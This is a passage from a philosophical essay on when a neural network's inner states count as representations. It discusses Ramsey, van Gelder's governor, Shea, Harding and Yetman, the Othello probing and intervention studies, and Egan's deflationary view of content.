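They could also have repeated their point about kangaroos, since a feature for Texas is active for a moment and stands for a place, whereas a belief lasts and represents the place as being a certain way. If the model has a lasting belief that Dallas is in Texas, it must be in the weights that connect the Dallas features to the Texas features, and those weights also affect much else. Attempts to edit single facts in the weights have had the mixed results described earlier. A more direct approach is to divide the weights into parts that add up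 to the original network, so that any input needs only a few of them, much as (4, −2) was divided into (1, 1) and (3, −3). Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues did this in 2025 for several toy networks, including one with superposition, and recovered the parts they knew were there. To deal with the Henry example, someone would have to do this for a network that has learned about keys and refrigerators along with everything else, remove the part for one belief, and find that the network had lost nothing else.

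## When an inner state of a network counts as a representation

The researchers who replaced Texas with California inside a language model assumed that the activation patterns they manipulated represented those places. Eliminativists about representation would object, though Churchland, who rejects only beliefs, would not. They hold that a pattern of activation is a cause like any other, and that calling it a representation of Texas adds nothing to the explanation of what the network does.

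### Ramsey's challenge

William Ramsey made the best-known case for being suspicious of claims about inner representations in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. He asks anyone who posits a representation in the head to say what job it does there that a mere link in a causal chain could not do. A gun's firing pin, for example, moves when somebody pulls the trigger, and its function is to pass the pull on to the cartridge, but nobody thinks that it represents the trigger. Ramsey does not claim that there are no representations in the head.

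Neuroscientists often describe cells as detectors. When a small dark object crosses a frog's field of view, certain cells become active and the frog snaps at it, so people say that the cells represent flies. Ramsey answers that the cells only relay a cause to an effect, as a gun's firing pin does. He also rejects the claim that a network's weights tacitly represent what it has learned. The weights dispose the network to respond in certain ways, but a bridge's girders also dispose it to carry lorries, and they don't represent lorries. He could therefore accept that a network has tacit knowledge of a rule in Davies's sense, which requires only that the responses fitting the rule share a cause, and still deny that anything in the network represents the rule.

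The symbols in a classical program pass his test, and so do inner models. The philosopher Robert Cummins described a car that gets through a maze with the help of a slotted card. The slot bends where the route bends, and as the car moves forward, a pin runs along the slot and turns the wheels. The card guides the car because its shape matches the maze. If the slot has an extra bend, the car hits a wall, and the natural explanation is that the card misrepresents the maze. A car that finds its way by bouncing off the walls contains nothing that could misrepresent the maze.

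Ramsey concluded that researchers who moved from classical programs to neural networks had mostly stopped explaining behaviour by representations, though they kept the word. Whether he is right depends on how sharply one can separate detectors from models. The column in a thermometer is a detector, but its possible heights are ordered in the same way as temperatures, so its structure also matches what it detects. In 2014 the philosopher Alex Morgan argued that there is no real difference between detectors and models. He added that even plants have inner models in Ramsey's sense, such as internal clocks that follow the cycle of day and night. If Morgan is right, Ramsey has to accept many detectors as representations or reject many models.

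### The governor of a steam engine

Suppose an engineer has to keep a steam engine running at a constant speed while the load and the steam pressure vary. One solution is a device that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the steam valve, moves it and starts again. This device would contain a number that stands for the speed. James Watt's governor, from 1788, does the same job without any calculation. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which closes the valve a little. When the engine slows down, the arms sink and the valve opens.

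The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that minds may be more like the governor than like the calculating device, and that the governor contains no representations. One might think that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. If the spindle turns steadily, the angle θ from the vertical satisfies

cos θ = g / (lω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, a speed of 5 gives an angle of about 38 degrees and a speed of 6 gives about 57. But the formula holds only while the speed is steady. If the engine suddenly goes from 5 to 6, the arms are still at 38 degrees for a moment, and as they rise they are already changing the speed they are supposed to represent. Van Gelder thought that "representation" was too crude a word for two quantities that continually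 shape each other.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arms of Watt's governor do represent the engine's speed, because the valve responds to them as a stand-in for the speed, and that Watt put them there for this purpose. The arms' lag behind the speed doesn't refute this, since a representation can be out of date. But Ramsey can say that Bechtel has only described a good relay, which returns the dispute to whether detectors count as representations.

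Another reply accepts van Gelder's example but denies that it tells us much about minds. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio pointed out in 1994 that some tasks concern things that are absent or don't exist, such as planning a trip or working out what would have happened if it had gone differently. The engine's speed always acts on the arms, but next week's trip can't act on anything yet. For such tasks, something inside the system has to stand in for the missing thing. A network that receives only written moves from a board game is in a similar position, because no board ever acts on it.

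### Shea, Harding and Yetman

Nicholas Shea gave a detailed realist answer to such doubts in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. He starts from tasks that a system performs robustly, meaning across varied circumstances. The system must also perform them because evolution or learning has favoured that outcome. A squirrel, for example, can reach a bird feeder from many directions and past many obstacles. If a system's inner states help it succeed because they stand in a useful relation to things in the world, Shea holds that they represent those things.

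Two relations can play this part: correlation, as when a cell fires mostly when flies are present, and correspondence of structure, as between a map and a city. Rats have brain cells that each fire in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the links among the cells correspond to the layout of the room. If a rat uses those links to pick the shorter of two routes, the correspondence explains its success. Because Shea also accepts correlation, he counts as representations some detectors that Ramsey would reject. He argues that the content explains why different movements all lead to the same result, which a list of each movement's causes would not explain.

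Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns conditions like Shea's into tests for language models. Suppose that BERT, judging whether sentences are grammatical, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher might suggest that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state of BERT can misrepresent a word's part of speech. Harding divides the network at a chosen layer, where the earlier part produces a pattern of activation and the later part turns it into an answer. The pattern represents part of speech if it carries information about part of speech, the later layers use that information for the task, and the pattern could misrepresent a word's part of speech. To test whether the later layers use the information, one can erase only that information from the pattern, which should make BERT's judgements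 worse. One can test for misrepresentation by changing a pattern that encodes the wrong part of speech so that it encodes the right one, which should improve the judgements.

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state R of a system to represent a feature z, without claiming that every representation must meet them:

- *Information:* R carries information about z.
- *Exploitability:* the system is able to use that information.
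- *Behaviour:* using it enables robust behaviour related to z.
- *Role:* R is one of the causes in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman does not require that R be able to misrepresent z, and also objects to Shea's claim that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time. A driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do fine by staying on them. So accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure, because how the system uses the representation also matters.

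The examples are good, but they don't show that representations need not be capable of error. The map with the wrong side streets is still wrong, even if the driver never finds out. Harding can accept both examples, because on Harding's account an incorrect representation usually, but not always, makes performance worse. Harding also explains that a state is incorrect when it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks. Yetman's conditions don't specify what makes a state incorrect. The rewired unit described earlier switched on for Berlin prompts, while the rest of the network still responded to it as a sign of Paris. It meets all four conditions, because it carries information about the city and the network robustly uses that information to give wrong answers. Meeting them establishes that the unit represents which city the prompt is about, but not that it represents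 the city as Paris.

The governor's arms also appear to meet Yetman's conditions. Their angle carries information about the engine's speed, and the valve responds to the angle, which keeps the speed steady under varying loads. Yetman mentions feedback loops like van Gelder's as an alternative to representation, but the four conditions do not exclude them. The conditions do separate representations from states that merely carry information, but someone who shares Ramsey's doubts about detectors will still think they are too permissive.

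### Information that nothing uses

The information condition is easy to meet and easy to misjudge. Suppose a feature has two equally common values, such as singular and plural, and an inner state matches it 90 per cent of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. The uncertainty about the feature is one bit. The uncertainty that remains once the state is known is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

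so the state carries about 0.53 bits, roughly half of what there is to know. A match of 60 per cent, which may sound respectable, gives only 0.03 bits. A state that matches 10 per cent of the time carries 0.53 bits too, because one can simply reverse it.

An inner state can carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use. For example, a layer might have two units whose activations are (1, 0) for prompts about Paris and (0, 1) for prompts about Berlin, while every unit in the next layer responds only to the sum of the two. The sum is always 1, so the rest of the network runs the same way for both cities. A researcher can still identify the city every time by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives 1 for Paris and −1 for Berlin.

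The pattern meets the information condition but fails the role condition. If reversing the pattern would change nothing else in the network, then nothing about the network determines whether (1, 0) means Paris or Berlin, or whether it means anything at all. A note nobody reads still has meaning because people use its language elsewhere, but a pattern inside a network has no such source of meaning. Real networks do contain unused information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, mentions information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access.

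The example also casts doubt on Yetman's inference that if a small, simple probe can decode some information, the much more complex network can exploit it. The subtraction is about as simple as a probe can be, yet the network as it stands cannot respond to the difference. It could have learned to respond only by acquiring different weights, which would have made it a different network.

### A network that saw only moves

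The most closely studied test of these ideas uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, and the list of moves doesn't record which ones.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 25 million weights on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or D6. The network was given no rules or picture of the board, and nothing to indicate how the sixty square names were related. Before training, the move it ranked highest was illegal 93 per cent of the time. After training, this fell to 0.01 per cent. To check whether the network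 had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on ordinary games, including those beginning with C5, that copy made illegal moves 0.02 per cent of the time. Some positions from the missing games can also arise from other openings, but the copy had never seen those lists of moves.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. For each kind of probe, the table gives the share of squares it got wrong in its best layer.

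| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| With a hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The probe results for the untrained network matter as much as those for the trained one. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about which squares the players have used, so probes do better than chance on it. Training the network made little difference to how well linear probes performed, but a large difference for nonlinear probes.

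Li and colleagues then intervened in 1,000 positions, adjusting the activations until the probe's output gave a different colour for one disc. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal one it included. If the change had not affected its predictions, the network would have averaged 2.68 errors, but it averaged 0.12. It averaged 0.06 on another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, so it could not have found the right moves for those boards by recalling past games.

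Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed why the linear probes had failed. The network did not classify discs as black or white, but as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Write +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then

(mine or yours) = colour × turn

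and the colour is likewise the product of the other two. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of two such numbers equals their product. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", the best got 99.6 per cent of squares right. Adding the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations changed the predicted moves as well as the earlier, more complicated interventions had.

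Later researchers confirmed most of this and qualified the rest. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and found very similar features of the board in all of them. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that a separate probe for each square misses the distinction between a square and the colour on it. A network could have 192 unrelated patterns, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents, or it could build them by combining patterns for squares with patterns for contents, much as Smolensky combined words with roles. Evans asked the same question about his hundred sentences. According to the paper's title, the patterns do share structure.

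According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the usual account is that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a shortcut can do well. Changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, however, so the network seems to use both the board representation and a shortcut. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues examined the network's individual units and described what it had learned as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules of thumb. This is compatible with representing the board, since local rules can keep a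 board representation up to date.

The Othello network meets Yetman's conditions, and Harding's too, because the interventions made it treat a square as holding a disc that was not there. It also does better than the firing pin by Ramsey's standard, because its states correspond to a whole arrangement of squares, and changing the state for one square alters the predicted moves as the rules require for that arrangement. The slotted card plays a similar role for the car.

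### Why a probe is not enough

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models (2025)* explains the Othello result with an analogy. A crow that has only heard two players call out their moves begins to call out legal moves itself. Outside the window, you find a grid with two sorts of seeds that shows the exact state of the game. To test whether the crow relies on the seeds, you have to move one and listen to what the crow calls next. Similarly, a probe can find an inner state of a network that matches the board, but testing whether the network uses that state requires an intervention.

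A probe can also succeed when the network does not represent what the probe is looking for, because a powerful enough probe can learn to do the task itself. The board position follows from the list of moves, so a probe with enough capacity could work out the position from any activations that preserve the list. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the standard precaution, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. They trained the same probe on a control task with random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the control task, its success reflects its own ability to memorise and is little evidence of what the network represents.

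Another control is to run the same probes on an untrained copy of the network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports on a network that had learned to design molecules. Linear probes predicted the drug-likeness of 32,054 molecules from its activations with a score of 0.586. The same probes scored 0.581 on a copy with random weights, and the untrained copy did slightly better for the size and weight of the molecules. Training had taught the network something, because only the trained one could produce good molecules, but the probes could not detect what. Without the untrained copy for comparison, readers could have mistaken the scores for evidence that the network had learned chemistry.

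A probe may also detect a different feature that happens to correlate with the intended one. Yetman describes how Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes were right between 72 and 97 per cent of the time on the original six sets of statements. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance, so they had been detecting something other than truth.

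Even a probe that accurately detects the right feature does not show that the network uses it. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues got high probe accuracy for properties that a model did not need for its task. Also in 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations and found that probe accuracy for a property did not predict how much the model relied on it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in two models that handle both images and text. In one, probes succeeded in every layer, but interventions worked in only a few. In the other, probes succeeded in certain layers, but an intervention along a single direction had no effect.

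A failed probe doesn't prove much either. The linear probes for black and white failed because the researchers had looked for their own categories rather than the network's.

### Good predictions without the expected model

The Othello experiments encouraged the idea that a network which predicts well enough will come to represent whatever produces its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. In Newton's mechanics, those positions depend on masses, distances and velocities, which also give the force on each planet. A network that already represented these quantities should therefore have learned to output forces easily with a little further training. When the researchers gave it that training, its forces were inaccurate,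 and the formula that best described them looked nothing like Newton's law. The formula also changed from one sample of solar systems to another, and for one sample it was the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses.

This may not show a limit on what networks can learn. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that transformers lack some very general assumptions, for example that nearby positions should have similar inner patterns and that the next step depends mostly on the recent past. Once the researchers built these in, the network learned the Newtonian model. The amount of past data the network could use also mattered, because with a long record of positions it can fit the shape of the orbit, as Kepler did, without using forces. Both methods predict the next position, so good prediction alone could not have shown which one a network had learned.

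Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello by giving every board position a random label of 0 or 1, training the networks briefly on a few examples, and looking at how they labelled the rest. If a network relies on the board when it learns something new, it should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one of them to output the whole board, it made mistakes, but the legal moves on the mistaken board were often exactly those on the true board.

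This result need not contradict Li and colleagues' findings, because the two experiments test different things. The interventions showed that a network uses its board representation to predict legal moves. The labelling test measures whether the network also uses that representation when it learns an unrelated task from a few examples, and further training may build on whatever parts of the network are easiest to adjust. Harding ties representation to a particular task, and can therefore say that the network represents the board for the purpose of finding legal moves. Yetman rejects this restriction, because a map of Toronto should help with any journey in the city. The Othello network's map is poor by that more demanding standard.

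How well a network represents the board also depends on its training. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recount an earlier finding about a network trained on games between human experts. It accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another, even though both openings led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these faults. Random play reaches the same board in many different ways, so tracking the board gives a network a large advantage over tracking familiar sequences. Another study, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), altered the training so that the network's work on each move could improve only the next prediction. This network represented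 the board much less well, which suggests that part of the usual representation forms because it will be useful later in the game.

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, used artificial worlds of 1,024 places to isolate the effect of training. In one of these worlds, "left" always undid "right". The networks were trained on 95 per cent of the possible steps, and the other 5 per cent could be worked out from those steps and the rule. Networks trained on paths that showed every place learned the training steps but did no better than chance on the rest. Networks trained on the same paths with the places in between hidden, which had to work out the combined effect of two moves, got at least 93 per cent of the unseen steps right. The results were similar for language models trained on family trees from Wikidata, a public database, with the names changed.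 Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" almost never worked out who was whose grandparent, while those trained on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" did so 73 per cent of the time. Neither kind learned that if Ines is Dana's parent, then Dana is Ines's child.

A network may fit its data perfectly without using the rule behind them, and a small change in training may make it use the rule. To find out what a particular network represents, researchers have to test it on cases where the rule and the available shortcuts give different answers.

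### Do language models only look things up?

A common deflationary view is that language models retrieve stored text and join pieces of it together. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that such a system would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of inputs and replies to handle unfamiliar conversation. Yetman takes this view seriously as the main alternative to representation. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 does not include 13 × 12, so a system that only looks things up should fail on anything new.

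The Othello network did not fail when a quarter of the possible games were missing from its training. Yetman also cites an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed a language model sixty numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They then shifted all the pairings together, so that each code had a wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model was very unlikely to have seen these pairings in its training, but it still scored 36 per cent. When they randomly scrambled the pairings, it scored 13 per cent.

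Current systems provide stronger evidence. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Nobody had written those proofs down, so the systems could not have looked them up. They may have combined known techniques in new ways, as most human proofs probably do, but selecting and adapting techniques until they fit a new problem involves much more than retrieval.

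On the looser version of the view, a model finds the stored item most similar to the input. Yetman replies that such a model has to sort inputs by their features, and that the categories it uses are representations. For example, a translation program that has never encountered "kitty" might match it to "kitten" because the two words share letter pairs, and output the French for "kitten". Yetman may be conceding too much to Ramsey's opponents, since a coin-sorting machine also sorts things by their features. But the system the looser view describes does more than give back what somebody put in.

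A system that goes beyond look-up may still not use representations. Yetman argues that representation is the only serious alternative to look-up, but van Gelder's governor looks like another. It handles new loads without containing a table, and people dispute whether it represents anything. A similar problem arises with Yetman's own example of a driver who reaches her children's school by an unfamiliar route. She may have a map in her head, but she may also have tried every street, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in that town. The new proofs are therefore excellent evidence against pure look-up, but they don't show what is represented in the systems that found them. To learn that, researchers have to look inside the systems, as they did with Othello, and nobody has traced one of these proofs in comparable detail.

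Success at a task may also depend less on a model of the surroundings than one would expect. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes language models that learned to carry out household tasks in a text game while learning to predict what they would observe next. When the researchers trained a model on the wrong observations, its predictions became about 30 per cent less accurate, but its success rate on the first attempt fell by less than 3 per cent.

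### Text or world

A state in a language model might meet all the conditions for representing where the Eiffel Tower is. Yetman leaves open whether such a state would be about the tower or only about the sentences in which people mention it.

We can't tell from information alone whether a network's state represents the Othello board or the list of moves. The moves determine the board, so whatever a state reveals about the board it also reveals about the list. There was also no physical board for the states to represent, since a program generated the 20 million games at random. The states could still represent positions in the game, because "this square holds one of my discs" explains the network's success with new games far better than any description of the words in the list. Since the game is abstract, it matters little whether we call this content part of the text or part of the world.

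What people write about the tower can differ from the facts about it. If most of what people write about a small museum puts it in the wrong town, a model that names that town predicts the text correctly but gets the museum's location wrong. The model's state is accurate if it is about what people write, but wrong if it is about the museum. On Shea's account, which of these the state is about depends on which outcomes training has favoured. Learning to predict text favours the wrong town. But companies also train their models to give answers that people judge to be correct, and if some of those people check the facts, this training favours states that match the museum's real location. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have argued along these lines that the states of some language models can be about the world.

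Bender and Koller think that training on text alone could never give a network states that represent things in the world. They imagine a clever octopus that taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages, but has never seen any of the things they write about. When one of them is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. That prediction now looks wrong, since current models give competent practical advice about objects they have never encountered. The claim about representation is harder to refute, because someone can always redescribe a state that tracks bears as one that tracks the word "bear" and its many connections. The longer that redescription has to be to account for everything the model gets right, the less reason there is to prefer it, unless deflationists are right that the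 choice depends only on which description is more useful.

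## Deflationism: representation as a way of describing a computation

The language model discussed earlier puts a museum in the wrong town because most people who write about the museum do. A realist thinks there is a fact about whether the model's inner state misrepresents where the museum is or correctly represents what people write. A deflationist thinks both descriptions are available and we should pick the one that suits our question. Saying that the state represents what people write helps explain why the model predicts web pages so well, while saying that it misrepresents where the museum is helps explain why tourists who relied on the model got lost.

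Frances Egan has done the most to develop this view. Her *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, sets out three claims:

1. Treating an inner state as a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it represents.
2. Content is not essential to a state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
3. People always ascribe content for practical reasons.

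The first claim is consistent with inner states having causes in the world and correlating with things in it. Egan denies only that any of these relations is *the* representation relation, one that determines by itself what a state is about.

### Reaching for a cup

Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, illustrates the view with a theory of reaching by the neuroscientists Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise. In their theory, the brain works out where the hand is from the angles of the joints, and where the cup is from the image on the retina and the direction of the eyes and head. It then subtracts one position from the other and turns the result into changes of joint angle. If the cup is 30 centimetres to the right and 40 in front, and the hand is 10 to the right and 25 in front, then

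(30, 40) − (10, 25) = (20, 15)

and the hand has to move 20 centimetres to the right and 15 forward.

Neurons subtract vectors, in this sense, if we can pair their states with vectors so that the states paired with (30, 40) and (10, 25) cause the state paired with (20, 15), and likewise for other positions. Egan calls the vectors the states' mathematical content. She counts this content as part of the theory because it summarises how the states cause one another. But the mathematical content is not specific to cups. A sailor who knows the way from the home port to both the ship and a buried treasure can do the same subtraction to plot a course to the treasure.

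The theory also includes the steps of the calculation, the structures that carry them out, and general facts about the surroundings, such as that a certain state normally varies with the position of what a person is looking at. Egan thinks this is enough to explain why people's hands usually reach the cup. The statement "this pattern represents the cup's position" belongs to what she calls an intentional gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain. The gloss also helps us keep track of what happens at each stage, and early in research it can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

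Now suppose the person puts on glasses that shift everything 10 centimetres to the right. The brain correctly subtracts (10, 25) from (40, 40) and gets (30, 15), but the hand lands beside the cup. On Egan's view, we say that the brain misrepresents the cup's position because the person was trying to grasp the cup and missed, so the error exists only relative to that task.

Theorists also choose between possible contents for practical reasons. The frog's inner state correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Egan would choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how its visual system works. But nobody could justify interpreting the state as representing share prices, because it doesn't vary with them.

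To argue that content is not essential, Egan imagines a device called Visua, which helps a creature see by responding to the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate helps creatures see by responding to shadows. The two devices compute the same function in the same way. A textbook for both planets could say that both devices represent "edgedows", a category covering edges and shadows, but readers on Earth would find it less helpful than a textbook about edges.

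Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that this begs the question, because a realist need not agree that the two devices are in the same kind of state. The same instrument can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where one puts it. But a realist could also accept the example. The string of letters "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, so neither meaning is essential to it, yet it has a definite meaning in each language. Egan's second claim is therefore a weak objection to realism unless the third is also true.

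### A network that compares pairs

Psychologists sometimes show a child or a chimpanzee two pairs of things and ask whether the pairs are alike in being the same or different. A circle and a square go with a smiling face and a frowning one, because each pair contains two different things. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses this task to ask what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. Here is a simplified version of its hand-built network. Each item is coded as 0 or 1, and four hidden units compare the items:

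h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first two items match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. The other two units do the same for the second pair. The output is

y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|

which is 0 when the answer is yes and 1 when it is no. For the input (0, 1, 0, 1), both pairs differ, so y = |1 − 1| = 0.

In Egan's division, the weights, the activations and the function (compare each pair of inputs, then compare the results) belong to the theory. If x₃ and x₄ stand for facial expressions, we can add that h₃ and h₄ together represent whether two faces have the same expression. If the next experiment uses arrows that point up or down, we will say instead that h₃ and h₄ together represent whether two arrows point the same way, even though the network hasn't changed.

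The same division applies to the Othello network. The theory would describe the patterns of activation, their correlation with positions on the board, and their effects on the predicted moves. Saying that a pattern represents one of the player's discs on E3 would be a gloss. Egan holds that a network model posits representations if it identifies patterns that have causal effects and assigns them contents. It follows that the patterns already affected the predicted moves before any researcher examined them, but were not yet about anything.

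### What deflationism is not

Fictionalists hold that talk of mental representations is a useful fiction, like a physics teacher's description of electrons as tiny planets. Egan rejects this because the states she calls representations have effects, and fictional things can't cause anything. These states, or vehicles, are real, and only their content depends on how we describe them.

Eliminativists about representation agree with Egan that no inner state has content as a matter of fact. But they usually want scientists to stop talking as if it did, while Egan thinks scientists need to talk that way to show that a theory explains seeing or reaching and not just some mathematics. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that her position is unstable, because if content is only a label, the main reason for positing representations is gone and we should conclude that some thinking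 has no content. Egan could accept most of this, since on her view the theory proper already leaves out everyday content. She and the eliminativists would then disagree mainly about the value of the gloss, the talk of content that scientists add to the theory.

People also use "deflationary" for the claim that a language model is "just" predicting the next word. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the word to arguments that try to debunk the idea that language models have minds. Egan's view does not support such arguments. "Predicting the next word" describes the model's task but not the computation it uses to do it, and Egan is a realist about the computation. Her account of content also applies to both people and machines. If someone concludes that a model lacks something people have because its states have content only under a useful description, they need a separate argument that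 people's states are different.

### Chomsky and Rey

Chomsky goes further than Egan. Linguists say the mind represents noun phrases, and vision scientists say it represents edges, but in Chomsky's view "representation" in such theories does not mean "representation *of*" something. Egan traces the idea to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. There are no unicorns for a picture of a unicorn to be related to. We might better call it a unicorn-picture, a kind of picture. Similarly, a noun-phrase representation would be a kind of inner structure that theorists identify by its role in processing language. Chomsky regards everything else people say about such structures as informal motivation.

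Egan agrees with Chomsky that everyday content has no place in the theory itself, but objects to his view on two grounds. First, if any inner state that helps to produce intelligent behaviour is a representation, far too many things are representations. Second, Chomsky wants to explain abilities that people can exercise well or badly, such as understanding a sentence, and without a gloss nothing connects the structures in the theory to success or failure at understanding.

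The philosopher Georges Rey defends "representation of" against Chomsky, at greatest length in his 2020 book *Representation of Language*. He cites the Kanizsa figure, in which three discs with wedges cut out of them make people see a white triangle that nobody has drawn. Rey thinks words and phonemes are similar, because speakers hear a row of separate sounds although the sound wave has no matching divisions. Chomsky would drop the "of" because there are no external objects to represent, but Rey would keep it because he thinks we can't explain what people see or hear in these cases without saying what their states represent, whether or not it exists.

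Rey's examples fit Egan's first claim rather well, because a state can't stand in a causal relation to a triangle that isn't there. Egan could say that the figure puts people in the state that drawn triangles normally produce, and that "triangle" is a convenient label for that state. This answer is less convincing for phonemes. If Rey is right that nothing in the sound corresponds to them, the state has no normal external cause to name it after. Egan would have to base the label on how listeners use the state, for instance to tell "bat" from "pat".

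### Does content explain success and error?

Shea's realist account ties content to the relations that help a system succeed. He thinks content explains why many different movements all get a squirrel to the feeder. In *Content is pragmatic*, a review of Shea's book, Egan replies that content plays only a heuristic role even in Shea's account, and that Shea needs practical considerations to arrive at definite contents. In his replies to reviewers, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2019) treats this objection as one of the main challenges he has to meet.

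Shea and Egan hardly disagree about the facts in the case of the cup. Both accept that a state of the brain varies with the cup's position, that the brain uses this state in reaching, and that people have such a brain because reaching was useful. Shea thinks these facts give the state its content, while Egan thinks they only make it reasonable to describe the state as having content. The remaining question is whether the facts favour a single content. Orlandi rightly points out that if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. A realist could allow content to be somewhat vague. But a vague content that covers flies, food and dark moving things is hard to distinguish from Egan's short list of acceptable descriptions.

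Egan has more difficulty explaining who supplies the gloss. Scientists ascribe content because they have purposes, and a purpose is a state with content. If that content is also a gloss, somebody must have a purpose in ascribing it, and so on. Egan does extend her view to ordinary beliefs and desires, which she compares to temperatures. When we say that water is at 20 degrees, we locate its temperature on a scale without supposing that the water contains a number. Likewise, we use the sentence "it is raining" to pick out a state of a person. The comparison shows how a description can be useful without being literal, but ascribing beliefs, unlike measuring temperatures, requires having states of the kind being described. Egan says that computational theories aim to explain our ability to represent things and have not yet fully done so. Until they have, deflationism is more persuasive about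 the early stages of vision, or a layer of a network, than about the people who study them.

### Perception and accuracy

The philosopher Michael Rescorla argues that the science of perception needs real accuracy conditions, because it classifies perceptual states by what they represent. His main evidence is the Bayesian models, which treat perception as estimation under uncertainty. Suppose that a block looks 10 centimetres wide and feels 12 centimetres wide, and that touch has three times the variance of sight. The best estimate weights sight three times as heavily:

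¾ × 10 + ¼ × 12 = 10.5

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found that people combine sight and touch in roughly this way. Rescorla argues that the theory is about estimates *of width*, and that if we remove the width, we no longer have a theory of perception.

Egan gives two answers. First, Bayesian models usually leave open which inner states and processes carry out the calculation. They therefore do not yet identify any vehicles, and it is too early to say whether the vehicles have their contents essentially. Second, if we take the models as accounts of what happens inside people, they specify a mathematical function that could be applied to any two noisy quantities.

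Rescorla replies that the numbers come from our choice of units, so the brain can't really be computing with them. Egan compares this to complaining that an adding machine works in base 10. The comparison is not quite right, because 10 and its binary form 1010 are the same number, but converting 10 centimetres to inches gives a different number, about 3.94. She has a better reply, which is that the function "weight sight three times as heavily" is the same in both units even though the numbers differ. In inches the calculation gives about 4.13, which is again 10.5 centimetres.

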